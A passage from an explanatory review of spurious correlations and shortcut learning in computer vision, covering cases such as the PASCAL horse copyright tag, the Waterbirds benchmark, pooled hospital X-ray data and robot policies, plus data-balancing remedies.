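# Spurious Correlations in Computer Vision and the Training-Data Changes Meant to Prevent Them

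## What a spurious correlation is and why networks learn it

In computer vision, a spurious correlation is a link between a cue in an image and the image's label that holds in the training data but not where people later use the model. When a model relies on such a cue, researchers call the cue a shortcut. The core feature is the pattern that belongs to the thing being labeled, such as the shape of a bird.

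A well-documented case involves horses. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs on which researchers compared programs that recognise horses, cars, trains, people and sixteen other kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a small copyright tag along the bottom edge, often in the left corner. The people who assembled the benchmark missed it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two programs with a technique that traces a model's score back to individual pixels. One program was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that turns small patches of the image into statistics and fits a linear rule to them. Its score for "horse" came mostly from the corner with the tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the program no longer found a horse. When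 they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the program's answer was "horse". (The Clever Hans of the title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and was in fact watching its questioner.)

The other program was a deep neural network, and removing the tag made no difference to it. Yet the two programs scored almost the same on horses in the test, 80.45 and 81.60 out of 100. The benchmark's test photographs of horses also carried tags, so the test could not expose the first program's reliance on them. The neural network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced a strip of plain blue. The network used the strip as evidence of an aeroplane, and its output changed a good deal when Lapuschkin and colleagues padded the pictures differently.

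### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each possible label. The function contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. Standard training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters that make the average error over the n training images as small as possible:

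θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's scores get further from the right answer. In practice, a computer lowers the loss with a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of images, works out which slight change to each parameter would lower the loss on that batch, makes the changes, and repeats this many thousands of times.

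A function that responds to tags can score as well under the formula as one that responds to horses, because the formula doesn't refer to horses or specify which part of the picture should matter. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one the training procedure finds.

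A model is usually tested by measuring its accuracy on images held back from training. This works if the model will later be used on similar images. A distribution shift is a difference between the training images and the later ones, and shortcuts cause errors when one occurs. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image-tagging service on photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

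They then measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. A network trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest mislabelled 19.06% of new pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine other locations in the region. The mix of species was similar overall, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate still more than doubled at the new locations. Scenery is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Cropped pictures still contain a little background, and they keep the lighting and the camera's own look.

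Spurious correlations come mostly from how people select data. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) list three sources in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*: datasets too small to rule out the easy explanation, datasets that heavily over-represent some kinds of image, and sampling noise.

Three kinds of model appear often in this research. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image and combines their responses layer by layer; ResNet50 is the standard example. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which ones to combine. It has fewer built-in assumptions than a convolutional network and, as Ye and colleagues note, needs more data. A vision-language model, such as CLIP, trains on paired images and text and can classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions.

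### Waterbirds, the standard test case

In ordinary photographs it is hard to tell how much a model relies on the background, because nobody controls which animals appear where. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset that controls this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They started from a public collection of bird photographs that records each bird's species and exact outline. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the birds of each kind on the matching background and 5% on the other.

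The result, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the counts:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background is the spurious attribute, the property that is spuriously correlated with the label. Each cell of the table is a group, which contains all the images with the same label and spurious attribute. The correlation holds in the majority groups, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and is broken in the minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. A group label records which group an image belongs to. Waterbirds comes with group labels, but most real datasets do not.

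Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" otherwise. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. Always predicting "landbird" would give only 76.8%, so the background is informative. But the classifier is wrong on all 240 images in the two minority groups. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, so its accuracy there is 50%.

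Average accuracy conceals this because it weights each group by its size. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of 4,795 images, or 1.2%, so a model can fail on all of them and lose little more than one percentage point. Hence the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P( f(x) = y | image x belongs to group g )

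where f(x) is the label that the model assigns. The background rule has an average accuracy of 95% on the training set and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Real networks fall somewhere in between. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds in the standard way, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set (with the groups weighted as in the training set) and 60.0% on the worst group. On the training set, it classified the images in every group correctly, including the minority groups. So it had fitted the exceptions, but in a way that did not generalize well to new ones.

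The 60.0% figure varies between experiments, though. Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9% from standard training of the same architecture, and Sagawa and colleagues got 21.3% when they added a strong penalty on large parameters. A gain in worst-group accuracy therefore means little without the baseline from the same experiment.

Roder and Schweighofer also trained without the 240 minority images, and worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%. A few exceptions evidently improve accuracy a lot. But the network still classified about a third of the worst group correctly, so it learns something about the birds even without seeing a counterexample.

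They also tested vision-language models with no further training. CLIP scored 31.5% on its worst group and 60.0% overall. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a newer model prompted to ignore the background, scored 70.6% on its worst group and 86.5% overall. CLIP's low overall score suggests that it has some trouble recognizing the categories themselves, in addition to any reliance on the background, so these figures are weaker evidence about shortcuts than those for networks trained on the dataset.

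### Simplicity bias

Every Waterbirds image contains two cues, the bird and the background, and the bird is the better one because it determines the label in all 4,795 cases. But networks tend to learn easy cues before harder ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) is the classic demonstration of how extreme this bias can be.

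They illustrate this with a classifier that separates white swans from bears. Colour alone gets nearly everything right except polar bears, while shape could get almost everything right but requires a more complicated rule. They measured this complexity by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes as well as possible using a given feature. A boundary with one straight piece is therefore simpler than one with four.

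They then built images by stacking a handwritten digit and a small photograph, each filling half the image. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to get the label right. After training, the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, and the network's accuracy fell to chance. When they shuffled the photographs instead, its accuracy didn't change, because it had learned only the digits and nothing about cars and trucks.

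In artificial data made of plain numbers, Shah and colleagues found the same preference even where the easy feature was less reliable than the harder ones. Two standard remedies, averaging several networks and training on deliberately perturbed inputs, did not remove it. This is more extreme than what happens on Waterbirds, where standard training gets well above zero accuracy on the worst group, which suggests that the bias there is strong but not absolute. Shah and colleagues present the step from their constructed datasets to ordinary ones as a conjecture.

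### When the shortcut comes first

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) derive a condition for how strong the easy cue has to be, as groundwork for a method of selecting training images. The label y and the spurious attribute a are each +1 or −1, with a = y in the majority groups and a = −y in the minority groups. The share of majority images in the training set is α, the strength of the spurious cue is βˢ, and the strength of the core feature is βᶜ.

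At the start of training the network's average output is zero, so each image pushes on it equally hard. In the part of the network that processes the bird, all images push the same way, because the bird always agrees with the label. That part grows at a rate of βᶜ/2. In the part that processes the background, the majority images push towards the spurious link and the minority images push against it. The net push is α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1, and the background part grows at a rate of βˢ(2α − 1)/2. The network therefore learns the spurious cue faster when

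βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

For a minority image, the two parts point to opposite labels. If the condition holds, the background part outweighs the other at first, and the network's expected output for that image moves towards the wrong label. For a period early in training, the loss is therefore below log 2 (about 0.69, the loss of a fifty-fifty guess) on majority images and above it on minority images.

In Waterbirds the majority share α is about 0.95, so 2α − 1 is about 0.90, and the background needs to be only 1/0.90 ≈ 1.11 times as strong as the bird for the condition to hold. With a majority share of 75%, the background would have to be twice as strong. With equal shares, no strength would be enough, because the pushes cancel.

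The theorem buys its simplicity with some heavy assumptions:

- The network is infinitely wide. In that case the measure of how much a training step on one image shifts the output for another, called the neural tangent kernel, stays the same throughout training.
- Its random starting point is symmetric, so that the average output begins at exactly zero.
- It consists of two separate subnetworks with no shared parameters, one of which receives only the core feature and the other only the spurious one.
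- Each feature has the same strength in every image. Fazla and Hashemi also give a version that relaxes this.
- The result covers an early period of unspecified length and does not settle what the network relies on at the end.

A real ResNet50 has no such partition, and Sagawa and colleagues started theirs from pretrained parameters, not from a symmetric random draw. The 1.11 is also hard to use because Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave "strength" without a strict definition, so nobody can look up βˢ and βᶜ for lakes and gulls and check the inequality. The inequality is best read as an account of how imbalance and ease of learning trade off.

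Two measurements support the view that networks learn the spurious feature before the core one. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds and, every few epochs (passes through the data), recorded its output for landbirds on land when they showed it the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The response to the background settled much sooner than the response to the bird. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training after a small number of epochs, the network had 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% on the worst group, which is very nearly what it would get by classifying on the background alone. When they trained a network to convergence, accuracy on the worst group reached 60.0%, so networks do learn the core feature, but late and incompletely.

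### Why more data sometimes helps and sometimes hurts

Fazla and Hashemi's theorem describes the order of learning within one training run. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask what the size of the dataset does, and they treat learning as a problem of compression. Suppose someone wants to transmit all the labels to a person who already has the images. One way is to send a rule first and then send corrections wherever the rule's predictions fall short. The total cost in bits is

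L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the length of the description of rule p, N is the number of images, and D(p) is the average cost per image of the rule's imperfection. Their hypothesis is that networks behave roughly as though they were choosing the rule with the lowest total.

A simple rule has a small L and a larger D. With few images its short description wins. As N grows, the cost of its mistakes mounts up, and the core feature becomes the cheaper choice once N passes

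(L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core)

As a hypothetical example, if a cue is right 95% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.29 bits per label. If a perfect rule based on the core feature took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would give the shorter total description from about 3,500 images onwards. If the shortcut were always right, it would need no corrections, so no amount of data would bring about the switch. That fits the stacked digits and photographs of Shah and colleagues, where both cues were perfect and the network never switched to the harder one. Their finding that an easy cue can win even when it is less reliable is harder to reconcile with the compression account, under which that should stop once the dataset is large enough.

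The account also implies that more data can eventually make a network rely less on the core feature. Suppose the images carry faint signs of their source, and that knowing the source helps to predict the label. A rule that uses those signs is long, because it has to cover each source's peculiarities, but with enough data the gain in prediction outweighs the added length. Reliance on the core feature should then rise with the size of the dataset, peak, and fall.

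Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks on datasets of different sizes to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above five. In one experiment, the digit's colour was the easy shortcut. In another, a column of pixels held a watermark drawn from a bank of patterns specific to each source, which a network could exploit only by memorising the patterns. The networks switched cues at close to the dataset sizes the theory predicted, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed sizes. In the watermark experiment, reliance on the digit did peak at an intermediate dataset size and then decline.

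These images are small and artificial, and the theory compares rules that each use one kind of cue, whereas real networks blend cues and shift between them gradually. Still, the theory gives a reason to doubt that collecting more of the same data will reliably fix the problem. More varied data, by contrast, makes the shortcut wrong more often, which raises D for the shortcut and makes the network switch to the core feature sooner. The theory also suggests why pretraining can help, since a network that has already learned about shapes elsewhere needs fewer extra bits to describe a rule based on them. Lapuschkin and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their neural network was unaffected by the horse tag. It had first been trained on ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection.

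### The dispute over the word "spurious"

So far "spurious" has meant that a correlation fails where people will use the model. Not everyone means that. In statistics a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other, whether it arose by chance or because some further factor drives both. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12 of them, or 4%, relied on causation to define it. In 44% the complaint was that the correlation did not generalise to new data, and in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task. Another 28% objected to harm, and 18% to the model's not doing the task as a person would. (Many papers gave more than one reason.)

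A correlation is usually called spurious for one or more of three reasons: the cue neither causes the label nor results from it, the link is unstable across settings, or the designer does not want the model to use the cue. Often all three apply. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector that responded to a metal token in the corner of the X-ray image. Technicians place the token on the patient, and its position differed between hospitals. The token has no causal connection with pneumonia, its link with the disease would not hold at another hospital, and no doctor would want the detector to use it.

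But the three do not always coincide. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious, yet it is stable and useful for predicting tides. A stable correlation can also be unwanted. Most nurses are women, so a link between "nurse" and "woman" in a training set reflects a stable fact and may well hold on next year's pictures. A designer may still not want an image generator to return only women for "nurse". This objection is about how to represent the world, so testing accuracy on new photographs will not settle it.

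The background in Waterbirds is irrelevant by design, because the test set pairs birds with backgrounds at random. Outdoors, though, ducks spend a lot of time on water, and a birdwatcher who sees a distant shape on a lake sensibly takes the lake into account. If a model will only process pictures from one lakeside camera, training it to ignore the water might reduce its accuracy with no benefit.

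Of the three meanings, instability is the most workable for people who change training data, because they can test for it by collecting images from the setting where the model will be used and checking whether the correlation still holds. Someone has to name that setting, because no correlation would hold in every setting one could imagine, but Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely do so.

### Ways to change the data

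One response to shortcuts is to alter the learning algorithm. Sagawa and colleagues did this when they trained networks to minimise the loss of the worst group in place of the average. A training-data intervention leaves the algorithm alone and changes which images the model trains on, or what is in them. In terms of Fazla and Hashemi's condition, it can reduce the majority share α, weaken the spurious cue, or make the core feature easier to learn. People have tried at least the following:

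- Pooling images from several sources, such as different hospitals, so that one source's habits no longer line up with the label.
- Balancing the groups, by discarding majority images or showing minority images more often.
- Removing a small number of carefully chosen images.
- Recombining images, by cutting out the object and pasting it onto other backgrounds.
- Editing images with a generative model to produce counterfactual images, which are copies with one factor changed and the rest kept.
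- Repainting images so that surface texture is a poorer guide to the label than shape.
- Rebuilding a dataset around robustly useful features, which still predict the label after any allowed small change to the image.
- Treating several shortcuts in the same dataset together.
- Curating the enormous collections of images and captions that people gather from the web.

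## Pooling images from several sources, in hospitals and in robotics

A network trained on one hospital's X-rays tends to learn patterns specific to that hospital. Adding X-rays from other hospitals is an obvious remedy, but it can introduce a new shortcut. If the disease is more common at one hospital than at another, the network can predict the label by recognizing which hospital an image came from.

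### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested this on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems:

| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University | 3,807 | 1.0% |

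The high rate at Mount Sinai probably has two causes. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that turned Mount Sinai's written reports into labels also used a looser standard, counting a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

The researchers trained one convolutional network on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for outside testing. They scored the networks by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

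| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

On NIH patients alone, or Mount Sinai patients alone, the pooled network did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's images. Its overall score of 0.931 is higher because it also counts comparisons across hospitals. A network can rank a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia above a healthy NIH patient using only the hospital each came from. Zech and colleagues also scored a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it got 0.861.

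A small example shows where such a number comes from. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 400 patients at A have pneumonia but only 100 at B. A rule gives everyone at A a higher score than everyone at B. Of the 500 sick patients, 80% are at A. Of the 1,500 healthy ones, 40% are at A and 60% at B. Now draw one sick and one healthy patient at random:

- With probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, the sick patient is at A and the healthy one at B, and the rule ranks them correctly.
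- With probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, both are at the same hospital. The rule gives them the same score, which counts as half right.
- With probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, the sick patient is at B and the healthy one at A, and the rule gets them the wrong way round.

The rule's AUC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70, even though it uses no information about the lungs. At either hospital alone, it scores 0.50. If 250 patients at each hospital had pneumonia, it would also score 0.50 on the pooled images.

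A network can only exploit this if it can recognise the hospital from the pixels, which turned out to be easy. A network that Zech and colleagues trained for the purpose got 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images right, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, and about 96% of those from Indiana. The metal tokens described earlier helped, but cropping them out would not have been enough. When the researchers divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. (The grid belongs to the network's last layer, where each cell also draws on neighbouring parts of the picture, so this count is a loose guide.)

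A single hospital can also contain several sources. At Mount Sinai, a network separated inpatient X-rays from emergency-department ones without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for emergency patients.

### Varying the disease rate on purpose

The three hospital systems differ in many ways besides their pneumonia rates. To isolate the effect of the rates, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two large systems. Five percent of the patients in every group had pneumonia, and the groups differed only in how those cases were split between the two systems.

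| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well at Indiana as on new patients from its own hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its score rose at its own hospitals and fell at Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% confidence intervals for the most unbalanced group (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced one (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

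The first experiment also complicates the conclusion that pooling does harm. The pooled network had the best score at Indiana, 0.815 against 0.725 and 0.756, although these intervals overlap too. It was trained on more images, and more varied ones, than either of the others, so pooling may well have helped at a new hospital even with very unequal rates. But it certainly inflated the score that the developers would have seen before testing the network elsewhere.

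### COVID-19 scans and chest drains

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. In the example above, hospital A would then have only sick patients and B only healthy ones, giving the hospital rule a perfect AUC of 1. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, called this way of gathering data a "nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts. The detectors they examined appeared accurate but failed at new hospitals. To find the cues the detectors used, they mapped which parts of an image affected the network's output and also altered the images. Some maps highlighted the lungs, and others highlighted printed text, arrows or the corners of the image, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that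 detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*.

Pooling does not always leave such traces. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one suspected cue. If such a network can separate infected from uninfected patients, the cue is correlated with the label. Image sharpness and contrast were both correlated with the label in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists. Neither was correlated with it in three collections curated by medical professionals, two of which combined images from several institutions. Those three collections could still contain other cues.

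DeGrave and colleagues also warned that a test at an outside hospital cannot rule out shortcuts, since the same shortcut may work there. One example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors often insert to treat a pneumothorax by letting out the air that has collected around the lung. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that most X-rays in the pneumothorax class of their dataset already showed a drain. The classifier did far worse on patients without one, the group a detector is meant to find.

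*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports the same pattern in two large X-ray collections. The model gave pneumothorax a higher probability when a drain was visible, whether or not the patient had the condition. Adding images from more hospitals leaves this correlation intact, because hospitals generally treat the condition with drains and pooling can only break a spurious correlation that differs between sources.

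### Finding the risk before training

Photographs carry traces of their source as well. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros devised Name That Dataset, a test in which a program must identify which research collection a picture comes from. With twelve collections, their program was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% by chance. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with modern networks on some of the largest and most diverse collections from the internet. With three collections, a network was right for about 85% of new images, compared with 33% by chance. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), other researchers have since used the test to look for bias in pictures of licence plates, in driving scenes and in 15 public collections of brain scans.

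A recognisable source does no harm unless it also predicts the label. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool, G-AUDIT, that measures both things before anyone trains a diagnostic model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe how it works. For each recorded attribute A, such as the clinic or the patient's age, the tool first computes its utility, which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

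utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For the two hospitals with rates of 40% and 10%, the result is about 0.09 bits. This small amount was enough for an AUC of 0.70. If the rates were equal, the result would be zero bits.

The second quantity is detectability. The tool trains a network to predict the attribute from the image, then measures how much the network's predictions on held-out images reveal about the true value. Where the disease itself could reveal the attribute, the researchers train a separate network for each diagnosis. An attribute that scores high on both measures is a candidate shortcut.

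They applied the tool to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion photographs, with "malignant" or "benign" as the label. (They adjust utility for chance, so these values are not directly comparable with the 0.09 above.)

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
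| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The size of the original file has no medical meaning, but it can indicate which camera or clinic the picture came from. The network could infer the original size even though the researchers had cropped and resized every image to the same dimensions. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a dataset that combined pictures from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic's pictures often included a ruler.

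To estimate how much such a cue could harm a classifier, Drenkow and colleagues added to the training images an artificial mark that was linked to the diagnosis about as strongly as the real attributes were. When they reversed the link in the test images, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This deliberately bad case does not show that classifiers trained on the collection rely on image size.

G-AUDIT also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate cause of disease, so an expert still has to judge each attribute it flags. It can examine only attributes that were recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises the same objection to checks that sort test images by recorded attributes, since differences in how a machine acquired an image often go unrecorded.

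### Machines of the same model

Having every hospital buy the same model of machine may not avoid the problem, because machines of one model can still differ. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four photoacoustic imaging machines of the same commercial model. These machines fire laser pulses into tissue and record the sound waves that the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The four machines differed in noise, laser energy and the membrane on the probe. One had four broken sensors out of 256, and another had 32 sensors that responded slightly too early.

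The researchers then used images of 295 people's calves from two of the machines. They corrected the known faults in five steps, which removed much of the visible difference. A network could still distinguish the machines with an AUC of 1.0. Given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the picture, it reached an AUC of 0.98 with all the recorded wavelengths and 0.74 with only one.

Next, they trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs. Each training set had 96 people, half of them ill and half from each machine, and only the pairing of machine and illness varied. In one version, the first machine supplied 36 healthy people and 12 patients, and the second supplied the reverse. In another, each machine supplied 24 of each. The supplement by Bender and colleagues gives the resulting AUCs:

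| Link between machine and illness in the test | Trained on the 36/12 split | Trained on the even split |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the 36/12 split | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| None | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Completely reversed | 0.34 | 0.78 |

Anyone who tested both networks on patients with the same skewed pairing would have chosen the worse one. In the 36/12 split, 75% of the images follow the spurious correlation. By Fazla and Hashemi's condition, the machine cue would then have to be at least twice as strong as the signs of disease to come first. That seems plausible here, because the machine was far easier to recognise than the disease. Bender and colleagues found some bias even with a 30/18 split.

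The study was small, with 64 people in the test set, and the intervals around 0.68 and 0.77 overlap considerably. The two machines were different versions of the same machine model, so the experiment doesn't show how large the bias would be between two machines of the same version. But it does show a clear difference between two possible remedies. Cleaning the images left the machine detectable, whereas an even split made that information useless for the diagnosis. The network trained on the even split still encoded information about the machine in its early layers, which could matter if someone reused those layers for another task.

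### Robots that recognise the laboratory

A robot policy is a network that takes a camera image, and usually a written instruction, and outputs a movement. It learns by copying demonstrations, so the demonstrated movement serves as the label. Because demonstrations are slow to record, researchers pool them. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, contains over a million demonstrations, but each contributing laboratory used its own robot, camera position and short list of tasks.

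In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test three policies trained on this collection. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon task comes from one part of the collection and the can from another, which suggests that the policies responded to how the scene looked and ignored the instruction.

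Xing and colleagues explain this with a model of two pooled sub-datasets. Within each one, the task and the camera viewpoint vary independently. If the two share no tasks and no viewpoints, then in the pooled data the viewpoint reveals the sub-dataset, and the sub-dataset narrows down the task. They measure the strength of this link on a scale from 0 to 1:

link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two sub-datasets, in bits. If each has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the link is 1/3. The viewpoint still gives away the sub-dataset, but the policy has to read the instruction to know which of the four tasks to do.

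A second formula puts an upper limit on the link when the sub-datasets overlap, and the limit falls to zero once they contain all the same tasks and viewpoints. As stated, the limit is too low, because it doesn't account for how often each task and viewpoint occurs. Suppose both sub-datasets contain the same two tasks and two viewpoints. In the first, 90% of demonstrations show task 1 and 90% use viewpoint 1, while in the second both figures are 10%. The sub-datasets overlap completely, but the task and viewpoint numbers still match in 82% of the pooled demonstrations. Similarly, both hospitals in the pneumonia example had sick and healthy patients, and only the proportions differed.

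In simulation, the researchers paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions and a second range with a second set, then tested policies on the swapped pairs. Widening the viewpoint range within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced reliance on the viewpoint in all three types of policy they tested. But more variety did not always help. When they raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, they in effect split two sub-datasets into ten single-task ones, and one policy's success on the swapped pairs fell to zero.

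They also tried two changes to the data on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, on one object filmed from camera A and another from camera B. They then asked the robot for each object while it used the other camera. People rated how much the robot followed the camera cue instead of the instruction.

| Training data | Reliance on the camera cue | Success rate |
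|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| With a third object, filmed from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The result with the third object is more surprising, because the new demonstrations never showed the first two objects from the other camera. In those demonstrations, the camera changed but the right movement still depended on the same instruction. For the artificial views, a generative model redrew every image from the opposite camera's position. This requires no new data collection but can introduce errors in the images. Swapping objects between scenes by image editing also reduced the policy's reliance on the shortcut, but in that test the researchers measured only which object the robot moved toward, not whether it completed the task.

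These tests are small, and nobody has yet shown that the same changes work on the full collection. Xing and colleagues point out that some leading policies, including π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, largely avoid Open X-Embodiment in favour of more controlled data. That fits their account, but the developers may have had other reasons. Such policies are still fragile. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on a simulated coffee-making task. When they placed a few irrelevant objects on the table, its success rate fell from 90% to 58%.

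### When pooling helps

The hospital and robot experiments point to the same condition. Pooling is safe from this particular shortcut when the source gives no information about the label:

P(label | source) = P(label), for every source

If every site in a hospital dataset has the same disease rate, recognising the scanner does not help a network predict the disease, even if it recognises every scanner perfectly. The equivalent in a robot dataset is for laboratories to share tasks and viewpoints in similar proportions, though even one shared task can help. Bender and colleagues expect that adding many machines would also make the distinctive traits of each machine's images a weaker cue, if every machine contributes enough people with and without the disease.

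Equalizing label rates across sources is much easier while collecting data than afterwards. To lower Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate to the NIH's by discarding images, Zech and colleagues would have had to remove about 14,200 of Mount Sinai's 14,515 positive X-rays. Raising the NIH's rate to Mount Sinai's would have meant removing about 108,000 of the NIH's 110,767 negative X-rays.

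## Balancing the groups in Waterbirds and CelebA

Researchers who work on Waterbirds often balance the dataset by discarding most of it. The smallest of its four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 images, so they cut each of the other groups down to 56. Another method is to keep all the images and give those in small groups more influence on training. Both methods require group labels.

### Subsampling and reweighting

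Subsampling draws the same number of images at random from every group g, namely the size of the smallest group:

m = min over groups g of n_g

where n_g is the number of images in group g. In Waterbirds, this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images, or 4.7%. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 112 of them, or 50%, compared with 95% on the full set. By Fazla and Hashemi's condition, a network should then no longer learn the background first.

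Reweighting keeps every image but multiplies its loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data, p_g = n_g / n:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ (1/p_g(i)) · ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where g(i) is the group of image i. The weights for Waterbirds are:

| Group | Images | Weight of each image |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.4 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 26.1 |
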